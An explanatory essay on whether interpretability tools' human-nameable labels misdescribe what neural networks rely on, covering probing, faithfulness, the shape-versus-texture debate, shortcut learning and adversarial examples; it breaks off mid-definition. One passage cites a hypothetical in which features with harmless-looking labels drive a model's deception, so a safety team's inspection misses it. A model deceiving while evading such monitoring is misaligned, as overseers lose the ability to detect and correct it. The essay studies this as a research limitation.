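# Whether human-nameable explanations misdescribe what neural networks rely on

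## What it means for an explanation to misdescribe a model

Interpretability research tries to find out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers learned in training, so nobody can learn how it works by reading its code. Many interpretability tools describe a network in words people already have, such as "stripes", "beak" or "deception". If the network uses a pattern that has no everyday name, the tool may output the nearest everyday name instead, which misdescribes the network. Whether this happens systematically depends on the networks, the tools and the people who read the results.

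### Networks, activations and features

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, a small calculation that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A layer is a set of neurons working side by side, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. During training, a procedure runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that should reduce the error. After many rounds the weights are fixed, and the trained network is called a model. Because training measures error only in the final output, it doesn't require the calculations in between to use human categories.

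When a trained network processes a photograph or a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. A feature is any property of the input that the network computes and can use, whether or not people have a word for it. A human-nameable concept is a category that people can recognise and state in a word or short phrase. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, similarly requires that at least one person use the concept and be able to communicate effectively about it. Usage varies. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve "feature" for internal structures that match a human-interpretable concept, but say that "concepts" "need not admit a natural human description".

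An interpretability tool takes in a trained network, some inputs and usually the activations those inputs produce. It gives out something a person can read. The software library that Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) present in *INTERPRETO* contains two common types. An attribution tool scores the parts of one input: for an emotion classifier and the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!", it gives "thrilled" most of the credit for the answer "joy". A concept tool works in four steps:

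1. It cuts the network at some layer and collects the activations for a whole dataset.
2. It fits a second, simpler model that finds recurring patterns in those activations.
3. It attaches a human-readable label to each pattern, for instance by looking at the inputs where the pattern is strongest, or by having a language model propose a name.
4. It estimates how much each pattern contributes to the output.

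An explanation introduces words only when it labels a pattern. The label can be wrong even when the pattern is real and strongly affects the output.

### Relying on a feature and merely containing it

A network relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes the output. A weaker claim is that a property is decodable, meaning that someone can recover it from the network's activations. Researchers usually test this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

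*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that what a probe can read from a network's activations can differ from what the network relies on. Huang and Chang trained an image network to count black shapes on a grid until it made no mistakes. The network cuts each picture into patches and carries a separate list of numbers, or activation, for each patch through its 12 layers. They ran it on a picture with two shapes and on a copy with one shape removed, then moved a single patch's activation from the first run into the second. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from a patch containing a shape more than 90% of the time, yet moving that patch's activation did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but the same operation changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the patch showed the same square in both pictures.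 Decodability can therefore overstate or understate reliance. The experiment used one network and 20 pairs of toy pictures, so it shows that these mismatches occur but not how common they are.

The gap between what a probe can decode and what a model relies on also appears in language models. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed grammatical properties from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and found that how well a probe could decode a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truthfulness probe on a newer model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It split the activation into 16,384 learned components and ranked them by how closely they aligned with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two top-200 lists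 shared 22 components, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Deleting components that were on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting components that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%.

Intervention can also miss causes. If two rocks hit a bottle and either alone would have shattered it, the bottle still breaks when one is taken away. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) applies this old puzzle to neural networks, where redundancy is very common, and concludes that tests which change one component at a time systematically miss such causes. So although a change in the output is good evidence that a network relies on a component, the absence of a change is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

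### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what the network relies on, and plausible if it makes sense to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping the two strictly apart, and illustrated this with an invented tool that highlights words in a text. The tool highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. Such explanations can be plausible and useful, but they are not faithful, because the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its predictions.

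Closer reading cannot show whether an explanation misdescribes a model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, so readers' approval measures only its plausibility. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) noted that faithfulness had no accepted metric, and suggested that training language models on human feedback may make their self-explanations less faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can assess it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

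Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so it will disagree with the model on some inputs. If every disagreement counted as misdescription, all explanations would misdescribe their models, and the label would not help anyone tell better explanations from worse ones. How large the disagreements are, and whether they tend in one direction, matters more than whether they exist.

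### A mushroom classifier

Suppose a network sorts photographs of mushrooms into poisonous and edible by relying on a fine speckle, roughly how sharply the brightness changes between neighbouring points, averaged over the whole cap. People have no word for this quantity and would not notice it in a photograph. In the network's data, caps with a lot of speckle are nearly always red. An interpretability tool run on the network reports "red cap".

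The explanation that the model relies on redness is plausible because many people expect poisonous mushrooms to be red. A probe will also seem to confirm it, because speckle and redness go together and the probe can recover "red" from an activation that encodes only the speckle value. Only an intervention reveals the error. Recolouring a speckled cap brown leaves the output at "poisonous", while smoothing the speckle off a red cap changes it to "edible". Researchers have made similar edits to real photographs, using shape and texture in place of colour and speckle. Conversely, a formula for the speckle statistic would be a faithful explanation that few readers would find convincing.

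The same classifier can illustrate four kinds of misdescription.

| Kind | The network relies on | The tool reports |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | speckle and white gills | "white gills" |
| Substitution by a related concept | speckle | "red cap" |
| Label too broad or too narrow | fine speckle, on caps of any colour | "patterned cap" (too broad) or "speckled red cap" (too narrow) |
| False attribution | speckle | the speckle statistic, plus "ring on the stem" |

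Substitution omits the feature the model relies on and falsely credits a correlated one. It is the hardest kind of misdescription to catch because the label fits nearly every photograph in the data, so the reader doesn't notice that the speckle is missing. Freiesleben describes how substitution can arise in a method that builds a direction in the activations from example pictures of a concept. If basketballs are the only orange things among the examples, the direction for "basketball" may stand for "orange". A careful researcher could think of "orange" and test it, because it too has a name, but nobody has the speckle in mind as an alternative to test.

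A more ordinary error is a label that is too broad or too narrow. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives an example, where "coffee" is too narrow a name for whatever the feature tracks.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about human-nameable explanations comes down to an argument with four premises.

1. Networks often rely on features that have no human name.
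2. Interpretability tools restrict their output to nameable concepts, or favour them.
3. When a network relies on an unnamed feature, such tools therefore report a nameable substitute rather than nothing, so their errors run in a consistent direction.
4. People who oversee AI systems act on these reports.

**Unnamed features.** One argument for the first premise relies only on counting. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) treats a network's possible internal states as an infinite set. There are uncountably many ways to sort those states into two groups but only countably many finite descriptions, so some distinctions have no description. The argument is correct but gives the premise little support, because nearly all of those sortings are arbitrary and no network uses them. The paper leaves it as an empirical question whether trained networks use any that people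 cannot express.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) cites work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted concepts new to human players from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. So a network can hold useful concepts that people have no name for, and people can sometimes learn them. The premise that networks rely on unnamed concepts doesn't require those concepts to be unlearnable. It would be false if interventions showed that named concepts account for nearly everything that affects a network's output. Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long enough description in existing words might capture any feature. However, most concept tools output short labels, not long descriptions.

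The second premise, that interpretability methods favour features people can name, has the most direct support. Probes need labelled examples, and other methods start from a trait that someone has already put into words. Pierucci and colleagues call the result "a systematic observational bias". Freiesleben makes the point about directions built from example pictures, since anyone looking for a non-human concept this way would first have to supply instances of it. The premise would fail if widely used tools routinely found features without names, identified by their location in the network and the effects of changing them. Pierucci and colleagues argue that this is feasible. Barez and colleagues describe the study of such features as underexplored.

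The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the easiest to doubt because a tool can return no label at all. Network Dissection compares the regions where a unit in an image network responds with regions that people have outlined for a fixed list of concepts. It scores the match as the shared area divided by the combined area. According to Freiesleben, only a small fraction of the units in ResNet, a standard image network, scored above 4% with any concept on the list. The others got no label, contrary to the premise. But a 4% match is very weak evidence for a label, so some of the units that did get one could easily have been given a substitute for what they respond to.

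"Systematic" is also a stronger claim than "sometimes wrong". The JCGM, an international metrology committee, divides measurement error into two parts in its vocabulary of measurement terms. Random error varies unpredictably between repetitions and averages out to about zero, and systematic error is the rest. If tools erred at random, running several of them on the mushroom classifier would produce a scatter of labels, and a reader could tell from the disagreement that something was wrong. But ten tools that share a vocabulary and err systematically will all report "red cap", and their agreement will look like confirmation.

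This one-sidedness follows partly from the second premise, because a tool that can output only names can never report an unnamed statistic where the network relies on redness. We need evidence of how often such a tool gives a substitute name when it should give none. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows at least that errors can be biased in one direction. It describes a small network that learned to compute an easy feature and a hard one, both reliably and both with the same role in the output. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations just before the answer, and the hard one for about 5%. Analyses that look for the largest variation will therefore tend to find the easy feature and miss the hard one. But this bias favours features that are simple to compute, and a nameable feature such as "looks trustworthy" is probably hard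 to compute.

An explanation that misdescribes a model can mislead people who act on it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasons. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. In a hypothetical from Barez and colleagues that is closer to AI oversight, a safety team inspects the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds none that drives deception. The team declares the model safer, even though features with harmless-looking descriptions still influence deceptive behaviour. The fourth premise would be false if overseers treated labels as leads to check, or if the wrong name didn't affect their decisions. For the mushroom classifier, the wrong name makes no difference until someone photographs a speckled brown cap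 or a smooth red one.

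## Shape, texture and how reliance is measured

The mushroom classifier was an invented example, but since 2018 researchers have made the same kind of edit to real photographs. They change an object's surface, keep its form, and check whether a network's answer follows the surface or the form. In the best-known result, image networks classified objects by texture where people used shape. Later groups measured the same thing differently and got different answers. "Shape" and "texture" are human terms, so the dispute is partly about whether a familiar name fits what a network relies on.

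### A cat with elephant skin

Most of these experiments concern convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide the same small filters across every part of a picture. They are usually trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Before 2018, the common account was that early layers detect edges, middle layers combine edges into parts such as wheels, and late layers combine parts into objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues called this the shape hypothesis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). Interpretability tools provided some of the support for it, since visualisations of late layers often highlighted object parts. Other findings fitted it badly, since CNNs could still classify pictures after researchers had scrambled the overall shape, and they did poorly on sketches, which keep the shape and drop the texture.

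Geirhos and colleagues set the two cues against each other using style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another. It adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its activations inside a CNN resemble those of the first picture and the correlations between the CNN's filters resemble those for the second. Matching the activations preserves the first picture's layout. The correlations are totals over the whole picture, so they capture which small patterns occur together but not where. Applying the style of a close-up of elephant skin to a picture of a cat produces a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50, a standard CNN with 50 layers, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% for this image. Nearly all the remaining probability went to a lemur and a black swan, leaving almost none for any kind of cat.

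The full test covered 16 everyday classes, among them cat, bottle and truck. From 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, the team made 1,280 blends, five for every pairing of a shape class with a texture class. (In 80 of them the two classes were the same, so these did not count.) Bottles have no distinctive surface, so the "bottle texture" was a photograph of many bottles side by side. Ten people saw each blend for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons, and four CNNs classified the same pictures. The score was

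shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of answers that matched the shape class and n_t the number that matched the texture class. Answers that matched neither dropped out. People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, with the other three CNNs between 17% and 43%. When the researchers told another group of people to ignore shape and report the texture, they still leaned towards shape.

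The team then repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that textures no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture was the same, so Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias came from the training data. A modified ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right class among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 10% of the stylised ones. This suggests why ordinary ImageNet would produce a texture bias. If small patches are enough to classify most pictures, training puts little pressure on a network to learn whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that standard CNNs may be taking a "shortcut".

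The experiment overturned the belief that CNNs recognise objects by assembling their shapes, as people were thought to do. It also cast doubt on using visualisations to infer what a network relies on. A late layer may well contain something wheel-like, but that doesn't show that the network uses the wheel's shape to classify the image.

### Doubts about the test pictures

Style transfer applies texture to the whole image, so the elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, suspected that this skewed the result towards texture, and tested a standard ResNet-50 on altered versions of the original images. Its shape bias was 21% on the unaltered images and 66% when the background was masked in white. It rose to 88% when the masked object was also shrunk to half size, because shrinking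 an object reduces its area faster than the length of its outline. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) had already increased a network's shape bias by altering its training images, whereas Wolff and Wolff altered only the test images.

Wolff and Wolff also trained small networks on artificial pictures that combined simple shapes, textures and coloured discs. The networks favoured whichever cue covered more pixels, and the preference reversed when the researchers swapped the cues' sizes. With size held equal, the researchers found no general preference for shape, texture or colour.

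Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, borrowed a procedure from research on how children learn words. A child sees an object with a made-up name, then chooses whether an object with the same shape or one with the same texture shares that name. For a network, the team compared activations just before the final output and counted how often each candidate was closer to the first object. With the original blends of shape and texture, the shape match was closer only 2% of the time for ResNet-50. As the background texture faded to white, that share rose for every network, reaching slightly above half for ResNet-50.

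Similar activations do not amount to reliance, though. Untrained ResNet-50s also scored high on shape, which calls for caution. Part of the effect may have come from the object and its shape match occupying the same pixels. When the team used new shapes and moved them around the frame, the untrained networks scored at chance, while a trained ResNet-50 still showed some preference for shape except when the objects were large.

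These critiques don't establish that CNNs rely on shape. Geirhos and colleagues had already run a control with white backgrounds, filling one object's silhouette with another's texture. The CNNs' texture bias was weaker in this control but did not disappear. Wolff and Wolff reply that a silhouette loses the contours inside an object, such as the line of a cat's leg against its body, whereas their masked pictures keep them. So even without a background, the result depends on how much of the shape the experimenter keeps. The human score may also depend on the procedure, since Tartaglini and colleagues point out that people answered by clicking on icons that were themselves shapes, which could have nudged them toward shape.

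### Removing one cue at a time

All of these tests force a choice between two cues, which can exaggerate a small difference. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each class, giving texture a weight of 1.1 and shape a weight of 1.0. On an ordinary cat photograph both cues support "cat", which gets 2.1. On the cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 1.1 and "cat" gets 1.0, so the network answers "elephant". It will follow texture on every such picture, so its shape bias is zero, even though it uses shape almost as much as texture. Erasing the texture from the ordinary photograph would leave 1.0 for "cat" and nothing for any other class, so the network would still answer "cat".

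Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. People and a range of networks classified photographs from the same 16 everyday classes after one of four edits:

- To break up overall shape, the researchers cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares.
- To break up local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid.
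- To remove texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but leaves strong edges sharp.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

The figures below give accuracy on the edited pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the unedited ones. CLIP is a network trained on 400 million captioned images. The version here is a vision transformer, which compares patches across the whole picture instead of sliding small filters over it.

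| | Without overall shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. They suggest that the texture bias reported in the earlier experiment may have been this reliance on local shape.

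That conclusion compares numbers across a row, which is less reliable than comparing them down a column. Nobody knows whether shuffling 36 squares removes as much shape as the filter removes texture, so a bigger loss may just reflect a harsher edit. Within a column, people and networks faced the same edit. In the texture column, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost 20%, so by this measure too the network depended on texture more than people did. But it also lost more than people did under every other edit, so some of the gap may be a general weakness with unfamiliar-looking pictures.

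Removal can also miss a cue that the network uses, as the earlier example of two rocks hitting a bottle illustrates. If texture and shape are each enough for the right answer, removing texture alone doesn't change the answer. Burgert and colleagues partly address this by removing two cues together. Networks kept the most accuracy when only shape remained, less when only texture remained, and almost none when only colour remained. This supports their ranking of the cues, although the result still depends on how thorough each edit was.

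Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are also imperfect. The filter leaves some texture behind, shuffling leaves some shape, and both add artefacts. To see how much damage the new edges between shuffled squares did, the team drew the same grid lines on intact pictures. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50's score fell to 54% with the lines alone and to 7% with the full shuffle. The lines therefore account for a good part of the loss, though not all of it, and the 28% figure for local shape probably overstates how much the network needs it. For the newer networks, the test may instead understate this need. Some of their training methods blank out or mix parts of pictures, which resembles shuffling, so their better scores may partly come from training on similar images.

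There may be no general answer to what CNNs rely on. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, on three kinds of image. Breaking up local shape lowered accuracy the most for everyday photographs. Results for medical images, such as blood cells and skin lesions, varied between collections, but removing colour usually lowered accuracy a lot. Accuracy on aerial and satellite images dropped substantially without texture, which makes sense for classes like farmland that have no clear outline. Reliance also varied between classes within ImageNet. The network depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of classes, but it depended unusually little on local shape for some, including zebras, guacamole and stone walls.

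### Showing each cue alone

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) still compared shape with texture but redesigned both the images and the score. They found three faults in the original test.

The blended pictures often fail to show the cues they are supposed to contain. In a picture of a keyboard repainted in elephant skin, only the elephant skin is visible. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape class and the texture class of such blends. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. They also agreed less with each other about texture, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29 compared with 0.73 for shape, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If people can't agree on the texture, it is hard to say what a network that "prefers texture" relies on. The low texture scores also cast some doubt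 on the human result from 2018, since people may have chosen the shape class partly because they couldn't identify the texture.

The shape-bias score is also flawed because it is a ratio. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of pictures and the texture on 2% scores 0.8, the same as a network that gets 80% and 20%, even though the second is right ten times as often on both cues. Kim and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny deliberate changes to the pixels. In one heavily trained version, sensitivity to shape fell from 0.56 to 0.43 on the new measure, and sensitivity to texture fell too. Yet its old shape-bias score rose from 0.22 to 0.74, which would suggest a large move towards human vision.

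The old test's remaining fault is that it considers only a few preselected classes, although ImageNet networks choose among 1,000. If a network's top three answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and "rabbit" is not on the short list, the test records "cat". With answers restricted to the short list, a set of CNNs gave the shape class for an average of 20% of the blends and the texture class for 30%. With the full list, the figures were 4% and 21%, so about three quarters of the networks' first answers matched neither cue.

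The replacement, REFINED-BIAS, never puts the cues in conflict. It shows them in separate pictures, drawn from 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive form, such as hourglasses, and their pictures contain only white contours on black. The other ten have a distinctive surface, such as cheetahs and strawberries, and their pictures contain only rearranged patches from inside the object. People named the shapes correctly 99% of the time and the textures 87% of the time. For each cue, the network's score is

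sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/rᵢ

where N is the number of pictures and rᵢ is the position of the correct class in the network's full ranking for picture i. A correct first answer earns 1, a correct class in second place earns 1/2, and one in hundredth place earns 1/100. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49 for the standard ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the old test. (The sensitivities they list, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50.) With either figure, the large bias is gone. The measure also gives a sensible result for the network that can only use 9 by 9 pixel patches. That network scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as it should if the contour pictures require seeing an area larger than a patch.

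The figure of 0.49 depends heavily on the choice of classes. It compares how well a network recognises some objects by shape, such as an hourglass by its outline, with how well it recognises others by texture, such as a cheetah by its coat. Kim and colleagues chose classes with an unmistakable shape or texture. When they tried less distinctive classes, the benchmark no longer showed a significant effect from any of the four types of training expected to encourage the use of shape. They also acknowledge that contours may not capture three-dimensional form or changes of viewpoint, and that no one has completely removed shape information from textures.

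Kim and colleagues also criticise the removal method. They checked whether each benchmark detected a shift towards shape in networks whose training should have produced one, and the measure from Burgert and colleagues often did not. But this check assumes that the training worked as intended, which is part of what such a benchmark is meant to test. Both groups still agree that a standard ResNet-50 depends on texture far less than the 2018 score suggests.

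### One word for three measurements

The three experiments can all be right about ResNet-50, because they ask different things of it and mean different things by "texture".

| Study | What happens to the picture | What counts as texture | Result for a standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | The texture of another class replaces the original | Patterns whose statistics are the same across a region | 78% of the answers that matched either cue matched the texture |
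| Burgert and colleagues | An edit weakens one cue | Fine detail that a smoothing filter removes | Keeps 80% of its accuracy without texture and 28% without local shape |
| Kim and colleagues | Each cue appears alone | Rearranged patches from inside an object | About equally sensitive to texture and shape |

Replacement shows which cue determines the network's answer when two conflict. Removal shows whether the network needs a cue, and showing a cue alone tests whether it is enough. Replacement and removal are both interventions, so both can reveal reliance. In the 2018 experiment, replacing the cat's skin changed ResNet-50's answer to "elephant", which is good evidence that the network relies on something that style transfer alters. The experiment is much weaker evidence about how strong that reliance is compared with reliance on shape, or about whether "texture" is the right name for it.

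The name "texture bias" is doubtful because small shapes and textures overlap. A wrinkle in elephant skin is a short contour, but many wrinkles together form a texture. Geirhos and colleagues' definition allows a texture to contain small shapes as long as they repeat, as in the photograph of many bottles. A network that responds to short contours over a small area would look texture-biased when an elephant's wrinkles cover a cat, and dependent on local shape when someone cuts the contours up and shuffles them, even if it behaved the same way in both experiments.

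In the terms used for the mushroom classifier, "texture" may have been too broad a label, or a substitute for a related feature. The 2018 study tested behaviour and didn't read activations, but its score had the limitation described in the second premise. Every answer it counted was classed under one of two familiar words, "shape" or "texture", and answers that fitted neither were left out. In Wolff and Wolff's repetition of the test, that excluded about a third of the pictures for ResNet-50, even with the restricted list of classes. This doesn't show that the network relied on something unnameable. "Short contours within a small area" is a good description in ordinary words, and Burgert and colleagues' "local shape" comes close to it. But "local shape" is also a human category, defined by what shuffling a grid destroys, and it could fit just as loosely.

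*Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, defends the original result. It reports both conflict tests and removal tests on simple, tightly controlled pictures, in which standard CNNs still favored texture over overall shape whenever the two conflicted. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to mistaking sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of whole shapes. This is compatible with most of what Burgert and colleagues found, since a network can depend on local contours and still make little use of an object's overall shape.

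*Position* also traces the bias to the architecture of CNNs and argues that more data won't remove it. The jump to 81% shape bias after training on Stylized-ImageNet is evidence against that, unless the retrained network was following local contours that survived the stylisation. Retraining on stylised pictures may not produce a human sense of shape. In *The representation of object drawings and sketches*, a CNN trained on them improved at recognising drawings but not rougher sketches.

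A narrower version of the claim that networks and people see differently still holds. Nobody disputes that people and standard CNNs gave nearly opposite answers to the same 1,200 pictures, even if the pictures were poor. Standard CNNs also lose far more accuracy than people when someone breaks up local shape. In a 2026 conference abstract, *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues still assume that people rely mainly on shape and that networks lean towards texture. They add that many tests use only an object's outer contour and leave out the inner contours and shading that also convey its form.

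The general claim that neural networks rely on texture no longer holds. Their reliance on it varies with the training recipe, the kind of image and the class of object. CLIP kept almost exactly the same share of its accuracy as people did under all four of Burgert and colleagues' edits. This doesn't show that CLIP uses human categories, because a network and a person can lose the same share of accuracy on different pictures and for different reasons.

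## Shortcuts and predictive patterns that people cannot see

People can see texture and local shape, even if they disagree about what to call them. Networks can also rely on parts of a picture unrelated to the object, and on patterns too faint for anyone to notice. The faint patterns matter most for the first premise, that networks often rely on features with no human name.

### What a shortcut is and why training favours it

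*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under other conditions, where the intended rule would still work. Researchers usually make a standard test by shuffling one collection of data and setting part of it aside. Any quirk of the collection then appears in both the training data and the test data, so a rule that uses the quirk passes the test.

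"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a small network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the objects appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Location, shape, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) could each be used to sort the training pictures, and nothing in those pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule.

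Training favours shortcuts because it only measures errors in the output. Suppose nearly every cow in a collection stands on grass, and a network that detects grass can already give "cow" a probability of 99%. The remaining error is so small that training barely adjusts the weights, and there is little pressure to learn what a cow's body looks like. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual training procedure tends to produce simple rules. Which rules are simple depends partly on the architecture. A convolutional network could not have used location to sort the stars and moons, because it applies the same filters everywhere. More data often doesn't help, since most cows in a larger collection will also be standing on grass.

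Animals take shortcuts too. Rats in one maze experiment seemed to distinguish subtle colours despite their poor colour vision, but they were smelling the paint on the walls. Colour vision was a plausible explanation that fitted every trial until someone controlled for smell, much as "red cap" fits the mushroom classifier's behaviour on nearly every photograph.

### Documented cases

Medical imaging has some of the clearest examples. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained networks on hip X-rays. They scored each network by the chance that it ranked a random X-ray with a fracture above a random one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The fracture network scored 0.78 on an ordinary test set. When the team balanced the test set so that fractures were equally common across patient traits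 and hospital details, such as the scanner model, the score fell to 0.52. Another network could identify the scanner model from the X-ray almost perfectly. Most of the fracture network's apparent ability to detect fractures had come from information about the patient and the hospital.

A pneumonia detector described by Geirhos and colleagues did well on chest X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token that appears on the scan. If 30% of one hospital's patients have pneumonia and 1% of another's do, knowing the hospital helps predict the diagnosis. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists a similar case in which networks used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors use drains to treat the condition, so such a network finds patients who have already been diagnosed.

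Language models take shortcuts too. The early model BERT did better than chance at picking the right line of argument by detecting words such as "not". Its accuracy fell to chance when researchers removed these cues from the data.

Newer and larger models may also have this problem. *RoentMod* tested several chest X-ray models, including foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Its software edited disease-free X-rays to show one disease, and the models also raised their estimates for other diseases. This suggests that the models rely partly on signs the diseases share, or on which diseases tend to occur together. The evidence is weaker than in the hip-fracture case because the edits are synthetic and because fluid in the lungs can look like pneumonia.

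### Shortcuts with and without a name

Shortcuts such as grass, a metal token, a chest drain and the word "not" are easy to name once somebody notices them. A tool that explains networks in human-nameable concepts could in principle report them if its vocabulary includes the right words. Whether such tools do expose shortcuts that researchers have planted is a separate question. Naming a shortcut correctly is useful because it suggests a remedy, such as covering the token or adding photographs of cows on beaches, but it may not be enough to solve the problem. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a hiring tool at Amazon still favoured men after applicants' names were removed, because it could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

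The hip-fracture shortcut is harder to classify. "Scanner model" is an ordinary name, but it names the cause of a pattern rather than the pattern itself. Few people could point to what in an X-ray identifies the scanner, which may be a slight difference in sharpness or noise. A tool limited to things visible in a picture would probably never output "scanner model". Badgeley and colleagues could test for the scanner model because the hospital had recorded it, and this revealed the problem even though nobody had described the visual trace.

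Sometimes the pattern a network relies on has no obvious name. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes work by Hill and colleagues, who trained a network to predict from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans. A knee doesn't show what someone eats, so the network must have relied on something that happened to correlate with diet in that dataset. The saliency maps, which highlight the regions that supposedly mattered, were spurious. Even a reader who saw a highlighted kneecap would not have known what the network had detected there.

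*Mask of Truth* found a similar limit with photographs of the eye. Its networks classified medical images with different regions masked out. Their accuracy gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays, but no sign of one for glaucoma, an eye disease. A highlighting tool could not show whether the networks used a shortcut for glaucoma, because a network can rely on the correct region and still use the wrong feature within it.

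The most extreme cases are what Geirhos and colleagues call high-frequency patterns, in which brightness varies over very short distances and which people can barely see. If a network relies on one, a tool that can only output names would have to return nothing or the name of something else. How much this matters depends on how often networks rely on such patterns, and most of the evidence on this comes from research on adversarial examples.

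### Pictures that look mislabelled

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a network get it wrong. In a well-known case that Buckner (2020) discusses in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, an invisible change to a photograph of a panda made a network answer "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers thought such errors were malfunctions caused by networks fitting random noise in their training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the altered patterns are useful for prediction, though people can't see them.

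Their definitions assume two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1.

- **Useful:** a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, that is, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. E stands for the average over the data.
- **Robust:** a useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label after the most damaging small change δ to each picture. Formally, E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where "inf" picks the lowest value that any allowed change can produce.
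- **Non-robust:** a useful feature is non-robust if it fails this test for every γ ≥ 0.

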